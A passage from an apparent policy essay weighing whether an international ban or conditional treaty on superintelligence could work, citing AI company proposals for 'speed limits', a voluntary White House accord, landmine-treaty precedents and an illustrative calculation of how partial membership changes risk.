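The leading companies have accepted the idea of limits but have not endorsed a ban. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies and "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

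Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the speed limit as a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Such a rule would be easier to write than a definition of superintelligence, but harder to check, because an inspector would have to know what thousands of engineers were using a model for. Critics quoted in the article object that the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. They are right if the rule works like most regulation and lets a company continue once it has waited and passed the tests.

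OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and relaxing those limits as safety methods improve. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. British arms manufacturers backed the Arms Trade Treaty for much the same reason, though they supported common conditions rather than a ban.

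The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. Auditors could give governments some of the information a ban would need, but the accord does not oblige a company to stop if an auditor finds that a model is dangerous.

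### Could other countries start without them?

Supporters of a ban can answer that governments adopted the landmine treaty without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. A group of willing governments could likewise outlaw superintelligence now and persuade the major powers later. But the conditional treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, according to the paper that proposes it.

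Partial membership matters differently for AI. Each country that gives up landmines makes its own territory safer, but a country that gives up superintelligence remains exposed to a system built elsewhere. Suppose that five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of building an uncontrollable system over the next few years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so is:

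1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

If a ban stopped three of the five developers, the total risk would fall from 41 to 19 per cent. If customers and engineers then moved to the remaining two, and each of these doubled its risk from 10 to 20 per cent by moving faster, the total risk would rise to 36 per cent. A ban joined only by countries without such developers would leave it at 41 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why it matters more which states join than how many.

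Smaller countries have some leverage. They could refuse to host data centres for forbidden training, or close their markets to models that had not passed an agreed test. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a plan under which states that met common standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. A group that included the EU and the countries that supply chipmaking equipment could cause outsiders real economic losses. But many of these countries depend on the United States for security and could face trade penalties like those it has threatened over chips.

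Whether the world can wait for a norm to spread depends on how soon the danger arrives. Campaigners took about five years to win each of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams. In 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues cited an estimate that developers could cross critical thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. These judgements may prove too early. If they are right, a treaty on the landmine timetable would come too late, and the best chance would be an agreement between the United States and China that others joined afterwards. Scholefield and colleagues report that some advocates already consider a treaty between two states more feasible in the short term. However, one of the two presidents who would have to sign it has just rejected international regulation.
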